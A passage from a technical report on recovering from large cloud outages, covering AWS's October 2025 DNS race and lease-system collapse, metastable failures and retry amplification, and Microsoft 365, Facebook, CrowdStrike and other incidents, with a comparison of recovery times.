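4. Enactor B, having finished, deletes plans much older than its own. These include plan 100, which is now in use, and the region's main name loses all its addresses.

The Pragmatic Engineer adds that the Planner had started producing plans much faster than usual. That would have made the race condition more likely, because the clean-up measured a plan's age by the number of newer plans.

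The Enactors could not repair the record because the loss of the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented them from applying a later one. The system was designed to let engineers quickly return to an earlier plan by redirecting a single record, but this time they had to restore the addresses by hand.

Engineers needed 50 minutes to trace the outage to DNS, and another hour and 47 minutes to restore all the records. According to Surfing Complexity's (2025) review of Howard's talk, so many alarms were going off that staff spent 15 minutes finding the one that pointed to the cause. The plans had long random identifiers, which worked for the programs but were hard for tired engineers to tell apart at night. By 1:15 AM Pacific time, a temporary workaround had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools that engineers needed to finish the work. The records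 were fully restored at 2:25 AM, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the empty answers they had stored.

After the outage, AWS engineers built a formal model of the system, a precise description that a computer can search for bad sequences of events. Surfing Complexity reports that the model showed the original design did not contain the race condition and that small later changes had introduced it. Checking only the original design would therefore have missed it. This is a good reason to repeat such checks whenever the system changes, though that takes a lot of work. AWS used an AI system to compare the model with the actual code, which may reduce that work.

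Every region had the same set-up, so the same race could have emptied DynamoDB's address in any of them. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide and said it would keep them off until it had fixed the race and added protection against wrong plans. InfoQ (2025) reported in November that the fix was still to come. The shutdown protected regions that had never failed, but it left AWS without the automatic system that normally added capacity and steered traffic away from broken equipment.

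### Almost twelve more hours

The database was reachable again by 2:40 AM, but AWS says the event lasted until 2:20 PM. Most of the remaining trouble was in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers. To keep track of its physical machines, EC2 has a management program that holds a lease on each one and must renew it every few minutes by checking the machine. If a lease expires, the virtual servers on that machine keep running, but EC2 can't start new ones there.

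The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region while the database was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to set up new leases for all the affected machines. There were so many that attempts timed out before the program could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program was busy but made no progress, which AWS calls congestive collapse.

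AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies cautiously, because a mistake could have made things worse. At 4:14 AM, almost two hours after the database came back, they began limiting how much incoming work the program accepted and restarting some of its servers. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

New virtual servers could now start, but many had no network connection. The separate program that sends each new server its network settings had a backlog of hours of delayed changes. Engineers reduced the load, and the program caught up at 10:36 AM. The throttles were still in place, and some customers who requested new servers received a message that they had exceeded a limit. Engineers relaxed the throttles gradually from 11:23 AM, and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 PM.

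| What held up new virtual servers | Pacific time | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty address record | 11:48 PM – 2:25 AM | 2 h 37 min | Repair by hand |
| Collapse of the lease system | 2:25 – 5:28 AM | 3 h 3 min | Throttling and restarts |
| Backlog of network settings | 5:28 – 10:36 AM | 5 h 8 min | Reducing the load and catching up |
| Remaining throttles | 10:36 AM – 1:50 PM | 3 h 14 min | Gradual removal |

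The original fault accounted for less than a fifth of this time. If engineers had found and repaired the empty record in half the time, they would have saved about 80 minutes, and might have saved much more because fewer leases would have expired.

The network backlog also caused false alarms that made AWS's load balancers drop healthy equipment. A health-checking system had started using new servers before their network settings arrived, so its checks alternately failed and succeeded. The constant switching added to the system's load and slowed it down. Engineers stopped the load balancers from dropping healthy equipment by turning off automatic removal at 9:36 AM.

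### Overload that outlasts its cause

Computer scientists call the collapse of the lease system a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its cause has gone. The term comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues. The paper, based on years of experience with very large systems, distinguishes the trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a broken component, from the feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded. In October the trigger was the empty record, and the loop was lease attempts that timed out and led to more attempts.

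A small example shows how such a loop works. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If users' software gets no answer within five seconds, it tries again, up to two times. The service queues up to 1,000 requests and rejects any others.

In this example, a service normally receives 80 requests a second and can process 100. If traffic doubles to 160, the queue grows by 60 requests a second. After a five-second burst, 300 requests are waiting. Once traffic returns to normal, the service uses its spare capacity of 20 a second to clear them in 15 seconds, and no user's software has to retry. But if the burst lasts 20 seconds, the queue passes 500 requests after about eight seconds. New requests then wait more than five seconds, so users' software gives up on them and sends them again, and these retries soon fill the queue.

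When the burst ends, demand returns to 80 requests a second, which the service used to handle easily. But a full queue takes ten seconds to get through, so every answer arrives after the user's software has stopped waiting for it. The software sends each request three times, and all three attempts fail, which brings the load to 80 × 3 = 240 requests a second. The service processes 100 of these too late and rejects the other 140, so the queue stays full.

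*Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) describes a service in this state as "up, but down". Its machines are running and completing work at full speed, so an engineer who looks only at how much work they complete would see nothing wrong.

Engineers have to hold back some requests to end the failure. If they admit 50 new requests a second, retries can still raise the load to 150, and the queue stays full. If they admit 30, the load is at most 90 once the older retries have died out. The queue then shrinks by 10 requests a second and drops below 500 within about a minute. Once answers arrive in time again, the retries stop and the rest of the queue clears in seconds. Engineers can then admit all 80 new requests a second.

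The general rule in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) is that the safe level equals the service's capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load. Here that is 100 / 3, or about 33 requests a second. If the loop also reduces capacity, the safe level is lower still. Below the safe level, the service always recovers by itself once the trigger has gone, but above it a large enough trigger can bring the service down permanently.

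Few operators would want to leave two thirds of their machines idle to stay below that line. Huang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000, if a cache answers the other 90%. When the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Operators accept this risk because the cache normally lets them run the service with much less equipment.

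The rule is also a worst case. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5, with up to three retries each. After demand rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the burst ended. The rule would have required cutting demand to 2.5 requests a second, but a cut to 8 was enough for a quick recovery. With about 100 requests in the queue, the wait was around ten seconds and the time limit was nine, so many requests probably still succeeded and needed no retry. During an outage, engineers rarely know how close the wait is to the time limit, which makes it hard to judge how far to cut demand.

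Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found about 20 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They judged that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures they found going, and engineers ended more than half by reducing the load. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common. These numbers are rough, because some cases were only plausibly metastable and public reports mostly cover serious failures.

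S3's restart in 2017 was slow because the system was large, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that retries kept the service down.

### Breaking the loop in advance

Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop rather than the trigger as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a computer scientist's analysis of the October bug, likewise treats the race as only the trigger. If AWS had fixed the race but not changed the lease system, any other long interruption of DynamoDB could have caused the same collapse. Fixing the race was still worthwhile, since it had taken down the database for almost three hours on its own. AWS planned to fix the race, test the lease system's recovery, and add a throttle that tightens as the queue grows.

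Retries are harder to give up because they hide small faults from users. Brooker warned that a team will see its daily error rate improve with each retry it adds, while the system becomes more likely to collapse in a larger failure.

The extra load from retries depends on how many attempts fail. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) calculates the total load by adding up the share of requests that reach each attempt. If half of all attempts fail and software retries up to twice, every 100 requests lead to 50 first retries and 25 second ones. In the example above, 80 requests a second would become 140, which is more than the service can handle. The effect multiplies when one service calls another and both retry. With three services in a row, up to three retries each and half of all attempts failing, the last service could receive more than six times its normal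 load.

Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services. In the worst scenario, their formula predicted ten times the normal load, but the simulated load peaked at only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues turned requests away. Retries still lowered the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%, because they took up places in the queue that new requests could have used.

A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of normal traffic. With a budget of 20%, the service in the example would receive at most 96 requests a second after the burst, below its capacity of 100, and would recover without help. In the five-service simulation, an adjustable budget brought the success rate back to 54.9%. That is slightly worse than with no retries, but the budget still allows the software to retry after brief faults.

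A shorter queue can also help. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that handled 10 requests a second, with users' software that stopped waiting for an answer after five seconds. After a ten-minute surge, the server did not recover when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 means a 15-second wait, so the answer arrives too late to be used. With 35, the wait is 3.5 seconds, and every accepted request can still succeed. The shorter queue rejects more requests during a surge, but most of those would have failed anyway.

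*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) favours changing the order in which servers handle requests. In its simulation of a retry storm, the failure disappeared when the server handled original requests before retries. It also disappeared when users' software waited longer after each failed attempt, but this made users wait longer too. The paper criticises earlier research for treating these failures only as overload, and reports one at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling instead. It argues that these failures share a common cause, in which two parts of a system disturb each other as each tries to return to normal. AWS's health checks behaved somewhat like this in October, when they repeatedly removed working equipment and returned it.

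Brooker objected that one remedy, special rules for overload, makes a system harder to understand, because the system then behaves differently just when engineers most need to predict it. He also thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new the problem was, since engineers in other fields had long known of similar ones.

### Clearing the backlog

After an outage, a service may still have old work to do. A reader who couldn't load a photograph will simply try again later or forget about it. But an order or a payment that is waiting in a queue still needs processing, and new ones keep arriving in the meantime. The time to catch up is the size of the backlog divided by the spare capacity:

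catch-up time = backlog / (capacity − new work)

If the example service stops for an hour and keeps every request, 80 requests a second build up to a backlog of 288,000. With spare capacity of 20 a second, it needs four hours to clear them. To catch up in one hour, it would need to handle 160 a second, twice the normal demand. AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* gives the same rule, that clearing the backlog from an hour's outage takes another hour at double capacity. It also warns that other services may not cope with the extra traffic while the first one catches up.

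A service that starts with the oldest requests can be late with every new one until the backlog is gone. Amazon's customers say they prefer to have fresh data first, so some of its systems move old messages to a separate queue and process them when they have spare capacity. Others drop old messages if a later update would replace them.

Lambda's engineers made a similar choice on 20 October 2025, when the service was short of servers and could not start new ones. They throttled work that could wait and gave priority to calls that needed an immediate answer. The shortage ended at 11:27 AM, but clearing the delayed work took until 2:15 PM.

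Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, took much longer to recover because its automation had created a backlog. When the login credentials of some machines expired during the outage, the automation tried to replace those machines with new virtual servers. EC2 couldn't supply any, so the affected customers' databases were stuck partway through replacement and could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing at 6:45 AM, but it began to shrink only at 2:46 PM, when new servers started to arrive. Staff needed another 13 hours and 19 minutes to restore the last databases.

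## When the operator cannot simply undo the fault

On 11 June 2026 a faulty release disrupted Microsoft 365, a package of email, documents and online meetings. According to Microsoft's *MO1387691* (2026), a notice to customers, engineers rolled the release back, and the outage ended after an hour and 56 minutes. When Microsoft 365 failed again on 12 November, the usual rollback did not help, and the outage lasted about twelve times as long.

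A single-point repair requires a known good version of the software or settings, working tools to send it to the machines, and enough healthy machines to take the load afterwards. In November 2026 Microsoft had no good version ready to send, and most of the machines that should have carried the load had stopped responding. Facebook's machines were intact in October 2021, but its engineers had lost the tools to reach them.

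### A defect from July

Connections to Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, pass through a gateway, which is a large group of servers that forward users' traffic. In July 2026 Microsoft released a fix written specifically for these servers. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, describes a staged worldwide rollout over several weeks. The fix then ran everywhere for more than three months without trouble.

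It contained a latent bug that caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for a lock that only one can hold at a time. A busy lock can hold up far more work on a large machine, because while one processor core works, up to 63 others can be waiting on a 64-core machine, compared with 7 on an 8-core machine. Under certain kinds of heavy load, the contention used up the gateway servers' processors and memory until they stopped responding.

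Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores than many of its gateway servers. The test traffic also differed from real traffic, according to buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a consultant's reading of the preliminary report. The staged rollout didn't expose the bug either, presumably because the load on the gateway never got high enough during those weeks to trigger it.

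Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, describes the bug as a Windows defect specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used. Standard Windows didn't contain it, so customers had nothing to repair on their own machines.

Microsoft blamed the timing on three simultaneous conditions: planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had said that nearly 14% of the servers were unavailable because of an unrelated issue the day before. The difference matters a little because an operator can postpone maintenance but not a breakdown. Microsoft maintained that without the defect, the gateway could normally have handled all three conditions together. That is plausible, but only Microsoft has the load measurements needed to check it.

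At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, an automatic failover (a switch to a backup) had moved Teams, the meeting and chat service, to the gateway system that Exchange Online used. Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems, and such moves are routine. It was early evening in the central United States, and the gateway handled the added traffic.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since official start |
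|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to Exchange's gateway | 15 h 13 min before |
| 16:03 | Monitoring detects more users with connection problems | 17 min before |
| 16:20 | Outage officially begins | 0 |
| 19:20 | Engineers work out why the load is so high | 3 h |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other early remedies have failed | 5 h 40 min |
| 13 Nov, 07:20 | Engineers start sending out the repaired software | 15 h |
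| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide | 21 h 57 min |
| 16:10 | Outage officially ends | 23 h 50 min |
| 14 Nov, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved | 35 h 55 min |

### How rerouting spread the failure

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to servers that still work. This is the right response when a few machines fail. The remaining servers share the same traffic, so the load on each rises by a simple factor:

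load factor = 1 / (1 − share of servers lost)

With 14% of the servers out, the load on each remaining server rises by a factor of 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16. With 80% out, the factor is 1 / 0.2, or five. Microsoft reported that more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point. If that share excluded the servers already missing before the outage, the factor was nearly six.

Conditions that are harmless separately can become harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gateway has 100 servers and its peak traffic would fully occupy 60 of them. A defect makes any server seize up when its load passes 75%. Teams adds enough traffic to occupy another six.

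| Situation | Servers working | Traffic, in fully occupied servers | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal peak | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 14 servers out | 86 | 60 | 70% |
| Teams added | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| 14 servers out and Teams added | 86 | 66 | 77% |
| 80 servers out and Teams added | 20 | 66 | 330% |

Only the combination crosses the 75% line. Servers then begin to seize up, and each loss pushes the others further past the line. Without the defect, this gateway would have had a comfortable margin at 77%. But once more than 34 of the 100 servers are out, even servers without the defect would face a load of more than 100%. Removing the defect is then no longer enough to bring the gateway back, because it also has too few servers.

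Real servers don't all fail at the same load, so a gateway near its limit loses a few machines first. This happened on 12 November, when load climbed gradually after Teams moved and isolated servers failed in some regions before 16:00. Automatic systems dealt with these failures, and the outage officially began only when customers were widely affected. buckleyPLANET recommends watching for automation that keeps repairing the same small fault. An earlier warning might have let engineers move Teams back or end the maintenance before the American peak. In the example, either step would have brought the load below 75%.

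The failure spread across the gateway in less than two hours. Barriers between groups of servers should have confined it, but Microsoft said a separate issue had kept them from working. As a result, a failure that began during American peak hours also cut off users in parts of the world where it was night.

The rerouting also made diagnosis harder. Engineers saw very heavy load on the working servers, which could have meant a surge of new traffic. Three hours after the outage began, they established that total traffic had not risen and that the working servers were carrying the missing servers' share. Twenty minutes earlier, Microsoft had paused all other releases and configuration changes as a precaution, which kept new changes from complicating the diagnosis.

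### Why rollback and feature flags did not help

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, who said that the normal tools could not quickly remove the defect because of its age. The tools he mentioned were rollback, feature flags and flighting, Microsoft's word for a staged rollout.

Older changes are generally harder to undo. The day after a release, going back to the previous version undoes only that release. After more than three months, it may also undo dozens of later changes, including security fixes, and other programs may have come to depend on some of them. Returning to the July version could therefore have caused new failures. Engineers also often delete a change's feature flag once the change has run everywhere for a while, because unused flags make a program more complicated. Even if the flag remains,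 it can turn off only the code its author put behind it.

Fastly's bug in 2021 was also several weeks old, but its engineers could undo the trigger by disabling one customer's setting. Microsoft had no such setting, because the trigger was a working day in North America on top of the extra traffic and missing servers. It could remove part of the load by moving Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive to another gateway. But by then, failed servers and waiting users were keeping the overload going, as in the metastable failures that followed the AWS database outage.

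So engineers wrote a new update that restored the connection-handling code to its last known good state in Windows and left the rest of the software alone. This was in effect a rollback of one part of the program. They had to build it during the outage because the good code, though it already existed, was not in a form that Microsoft could send to its servers.

The rollout began 15 hours after the outage started. Engineers spent much of that time on diagnosis and other remedies, so writing the update took less than 15 hours. By 22:00 UTC they had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the components causing trouble, and changed some servers' settings, without success.

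### Restarting servers under a waiting crowd

Restarting a server clears its stuck tasks, but the server immediately receives its share of the traffic again. During the outage, that traffic included requests from users and programs that had been trying to connect for hours. Engineers saw limited recovery when they shifted traffic and returned servers to service, but those servers then stopped responding again. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure this broad.

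If engineers at the invented gateway added ten restarted servers to the 20 that still work, each would have a load of 220% and all 30 would fail. To stay at the 75% line, they would need 88 servers working at once with the defect still in place, or at least 66 with the repaired software. Waiting requests would raise both numbers. Engineers must therefore either return a large group of servers together or hold back most of the users.

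Microsoft's engineers took groups of servers out of service, applied the update, restarted them and returned each group to service together, sometimes more than half a region at a time. They began in Asia Pacific and then moved on to Europe, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). In the example, a region with half its servers repaired would still be short of capacity at peak, which may be why the groups were so large.

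The last phase took almost nine hours, from 07:20 to 16:10 UTC on 13 November, but service returned for customers at different times. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, noticed his organisation's email arriving again around 10:00, nearly 18 hours after the outage began.

Email services have an advantage in such an outage because the sender's system can hold a message and try again later. Microsoft extended the time allowed for delivery so that incoming messages would not bounce. Desktop Outlook should have kept unsent messages until it could connect, though Office Watch warned that some messages sent from phones may have failed. Clearing the delayed mail took longer than restoring connections. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft was still watching the backlog more than 30 hours after it began investigating. According to 365Fanatic's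 *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November. By that measure, full recovery took almost 36 hours, one and a half times as long as the official outage.

Having a good version to restore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. On 29 October 2025, a mistaken configuration change broke Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that engineers blocked further changes and began sending out the "last known good" settings at 17:40 UTC. Microsoft declared the outage over at 00:05, almost six and a half hours later. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice from one of the affected customers, explains that recovery was deliberately gradual because the network had to reload settings and rebalance traffic across many machines without overloading them. The following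 month, Cloudflare's good file reached its machines in about six minutes. Microsoft could perhaps have sent its settings faster, but the network might have collapsed again if the machines had taken on all their traffic at once.

### How Facebook's engineers lost their tools

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours and also took down Instagram and WhatsApp. The company's servers were sound, and its engineers could have restored the earlier state if they had been able to reach the equipment. Janardhan, who led the company's infrastructure work, published *More details about the October 4 outage* the next day.

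Facebook's data centres communicate over a backbone, a private network of fibre-optic cables around the world. Engineers regularly take parts of it offline for maintenance. During one such job, they ran a command to check how much backbone capacity was available, but it disconnected every data centre. An auditing program meant to block dangerous commands failed to stop this one because of a bug.

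The loss of the backbone set off a second failure. Facebook answered DNS lookups at smaller sites closer to users. These sites announced to other networks how to reach their DNS servers. A site withdrew its announcement if it could not contact the data centres, which was meant to send users to another site when its own connection was faulty. When the backbone went down, every site withdrew its announcement at the same time, so nobody on the internet could find the DNS servers, even though they were still running.

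Like Microsoft's rerouting, this safety measure works only while most of the system is healthy. It helps users when it withdraws one bad site out of many, but if it withdraws every site, users can't reach any of them and the network appears to no longer exist.

Facebook's engineers depended on the same network, so they could not reach the data centres by their normal route. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate and repair outages. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network is down, was also down, and Janardhan didn't explain why. OpenAI's engineers faced a similar problem in December 2024, when an overload cut them off from the controls they needed to remove a faulty change.

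So Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. To resist intruders, the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the procedures for getting in and working on the equipment before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone.

This was still a single-point repair, since billions of users only had to wait. But people had to travel to the machines, which is usually a feature of replicated failures. A handful of engineers had been able to manage the whole network remotely, and without remote control, the travel and the locked doors prolonged the outage.

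Load became a problem again once the backbone was back. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, so a sudden return of all users could have strained the electrical systems. It could also have overwhelmed servers whose caches were not ready. Engineers therefore restored services gradually and had no further systemwide failure.

### A deployment system that damaged its own rollback

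On 28 September 2020, a faulty update to Microsoft's sign-in system, then called Azure AD, prevented many people from signing in to the company's services. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* explains that Microsoft normally released such updates in five stages over several days. The first stage contained no customer data, and the second included only Microsoft's own users.

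The program that managed these stages had a latent defect that made it misread the deployment metadata, the records of where the update should go. It sent the update to all five stages at once. Microsoft noticed within minutes and tried to roll the update back automatically, but the same defect had corrupted the metadata that the automatic rollback needed. Engineers had to roll back by hand, which took much longer. People who had already signed in could keep working.

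Here Microsoft had a good version, and nothing in its account suggests a shortage of machines, but it lacked a working tool to install that version on them. The staged rollout and the rollback both relied on one program, which is a problem for the usual advice to release changes in stages. An operator could guard against this by keeping rollback records separate from release records, or by making sure engineers can restore the old version without the deployment system.

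### Separate access and a second gateway

Operators have responded to such failures by setting up access routes that don't depend on the failing service. Facebook's experience shows that a planned route may not work when it is needed. A backup network may still need the main DNS, the main login system or equipment shared with the main network, and staff may discover this only during an outage. Operators can find out beforehand by switching off the main route and trying to work without it.

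Cloudflare's April 2026 drill with its backup access was a test of this kind. It gives some confidence that the routes work, but engineers have not yet had to use them in an outage as large as the one in November 2025.

During an outage in October 2025, Microsoft engineers moved the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their cloud services, off the failing delivery network at 17:26 UTC, 14 minutes before they began sending out the good settings. During a short outage in June 2026, Microsoft pointed administrators to a second web address for their control panel. Both steps gave customers a possible way to manage their services during the repair, but neither is evidence that a separate route made the repair itself faster.

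The clearest comparison comes from November 2026, when some Microsoft services could switch from the broken gateway to a second one but Exchange Online could not. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, while most Exchange Online users could not open their mailboxes. The services differ in other ways, but they had the same operator and faced the same failure, so the second gateway very probably explains much of the difference.

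Exchange Online had to stay where it was "for scale reasons", in Microsoft's words, which presumably means that the other gateway could not carry so much traffic. Providing enough spare capacity for such a move is expensive. If two equal gateways each run at 60% of capacity, neither can take over from the other, because it would have to run at 120%. Each would have to stay at or below 50% at peak, leaving half of all the equipment idle on an ordinary day. Redirected traffic can also endanger the service already using the gateway that receives it, as the Teams move did.

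### Practising the recovery

Facebook's experience suggests that rehearsals help, but the evidence is limited. The company had long run "storm drills", in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Janardhan credited these drills with giving staff the experience to bring everything back without another collapse. Microsoft's servers repeatedly failed as they came back in November 2026, and its automatic recovery was not built for this, but the two outages had different causes. Facebook's machines had only lost their connections, while Microsoft's still contained a defect that made them seize up under load, which no drill would have removed.

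Facebook had never practised losing its entire backbone. Its drills helped with the gradual return of load, which resembled earlier exercises, but apparently did little for the lockout that came before it. Janardhan said the company would look for ways to simulate the loss of the whole backbone.

A rehearsal also has to take place under realistic load, because an operator that practises failovers only at quiet times could easily conclude that they are safe. Microsoft's *MO1329260* (2026) describes a small failure on 1 June 2026, in which a configuration change required a failover of the website where people manage their sign-in details. The service ran short of processing power and memory as European traffic rose towards its peak, and the disruption lasted four hours. The Teams move in November likewise went well in the American evening and became dangerous only at the next day's peak.

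Practising at peak hours would be a better test, but it puts real users at risk. Operators can compromise by moving a small part of the traffic at a time and stopping when the remaining machines approach their limits. This would probably reveal a shortage of capacity, but it could miss a defect that appears only at loads higher than those tested.

Easier access can also weaken security. The protections that slowed Facebook's engineers slow attackers too, and any emergency route into a data centre must also be defended. Janardhan thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He gave no figures, and the case for this tradeoff would be weaker if such events were more common than he hoped.

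It is too early to judge Microsoft's remedies. According to 365Fanatic, the improvements promised in the final report extend into 2027, and some have no completion date.

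## Recovery times compared with failures repaired machine by machine

During the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, engineers could still send repaired software to the company's own servers, and customers only had to wait. CrowdStrike, a security company, could not send a fix to many of the computers it crashed in July 2024. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had crashed millions of computers belonging to other organisations. Restoring nearly all of them took more than ten days.

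### One field too many

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out configuration files that tell the sensor which new kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike wanted these files to arrive quickly and did not release them in stages.

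At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that supplied 21 input fields to a sensor that expected 20. As a result, the sensor tried to read memory it should not have. Parts of the sensor run in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking program should have rejected the file but had a bug too. The feature that used the file dated from February, and four earlier releases for it had caused no problems.

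The file went to every sensor version from February's onward, so staying a version behind gave customers little protection. The crash affected only Windows machines that received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, although the rate was probably higher at the start. Ten more minutes of diagnosis would have lengthened Fastly's outage by about ten minutes, but at CrowdStrike the same delay could have added around a million computers to the number that needed repair.

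### Why the machines needed hands-on repair

Computers that were still running received the good file automatically. A crashed computer still had the bad file on its disk, so when it restarted, it could load that file and crash again before downloading the good one.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told owners to try a restart first, preferably on a wired connection, which comes up faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, someone had to start it in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key, which the owner had to find first. CrowdStrike published instructions for making USB drives that could start a crashed machine, and a video for remote employees who had to repair their own laptops.

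For a virtual server, engineers instead detached its virtual disk, attached it to a working server, deleted the file and moved the disk back. They could also restore the server from a copy saved before 04:09, if they had one.

If every repair had taken 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years for one full-time technician. The true figure was lower because some machines recovered after a restart. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help, but even a thousand would have had 8,500 machines each. The owners' own staff therefore had to do most of the work, though they could work in thousands of places at once.

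CrowdStrike later regained some ability to repair machines centrally. It introduced automated techniques on 22 July, and the next day it added the bad file to a list of known threats in its cloud. A machine that kept restarting could then recover by itself if its network connection was good enough. Government customers had to request this cloud fix.

Many computers were back within hours, but CrowdStrike did not report what share was back online in the first days. Its first figure showed more than 97% of Windows sensors online at midnight UTC at the end of 24 July, five days and 20 hours after the release. Five days later, about 99% were online.

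These percentages make the repair look more complete than it was, because they compare the number of Windows sensors online with the number a week earlier, and both counts include machines that never crashed. If half of all sensors had crashed, 97% online would mean that 94% of the crashed machines had returned, but if only a fifth had crashed, it would mean 85%. The 99% figure could still represent full recovery, because the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

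The permanent fix took longer to reach customers. CrowdStrike added the missing memory check to the sensor on 25 July and expected to make it generally available on 9 August, three weeks after the crash. By 6 August it had also begun releasing the configuration files in stages and given customers some control over when they receive them.

### Finding the fix and delivering it

Recovery time depends on how many users have to be back before the clock stops. For a given share of users, *p*, it has two parts:

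time until share *p* is restored = time to find the fix + time to deliver it to share *p*

The time to find the fix is the same for everyone. Delivering it usually takes longer as *p* rises, because the last users are often the hardest to reach.

Fastly's engineers took 40 minutes to find the customer setting that triggered their outage. By Rockwell's count, 95% of the network was working normally nine minutes later. CrowdStrike found and withdrew its bad file within 78 minutes, at most about half an hour longer than Fastly took to reach 95%. Delivering the repair to 97% of CrowdStrike's sensors then took up to five days and 18 and a half hours.

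Rockwell's 95% figure fits poorly with his own timeline, so a stricter test counts delivery as finished when Fastly recorded the outage as mitigated. By that measure, Fastly's delivery took two hours and eight minutes, and CrowdStrike's still took up to 65 times as long.

Halving the diagnosis time would have saved Fastly's customers 20 minutes of a 49-minute wait. For CrowdStrike's customers, it would have saved 39 minutes out of nearly six days on a machine that crashed anyway, but it might have prevented millions of others from crashing.

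Cloudflare's failure of November 2025 is an even closer match to CrowdStrike's. Both companies sent all their machines at once a file with more items than the software could accept, and the software crashed. Cloudflare took longer to identify the bad file, two hours and nine minutes, but then delivered a good one in about six minutes because its machines were still running and its engineers could reach them remotely. At CrowdStrike, the crash stopped the computer that was supposed to download the repair.

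Separate installations don't always need separate repairs. If the bad file had stopped only CrowdStrike's sensor and left Windows running, a small program on each computer might have fetched the good file and restarted the sensor, leaving the owners little to do. An operator's own machines can also need technicians on site, as Facebook's did in 2021. Delivering a repair depends mostly on having a working channel to the broken machines, and operators of shared services usually have several.

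### Seven outages side by side

All times in the table run from the start of the outage. First recovery is the earliest published time at which some users regained a function. A blank cell means the operator's account gives no usable time.

| Outage | Diagnosis | First recovery | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | | 2 h 49 min | 4 h 17 min (S3 only) |
| Fastly, 2021 | 40 min | 49 min | 2 h 48 min |
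| Facebook, 2021 | | | about 6 h |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | within 1 h 18 min | | 10 days 20 h (about 99%) |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 min | 1 h 31 min | 28 h 17 min |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 h 9 min | 1 h 37 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | | | 35 h 55 min |

CrowdStrike's recovery took about seven times as long as the slowest of the others and more than 90 times as long as Fastly's, although its diagnosis was not unusually slow. Among the shared services, AWS took only ten minutes longer than Fastly to find its fault but ten times as long to recover fully, because of the overload and backlogs that followed.

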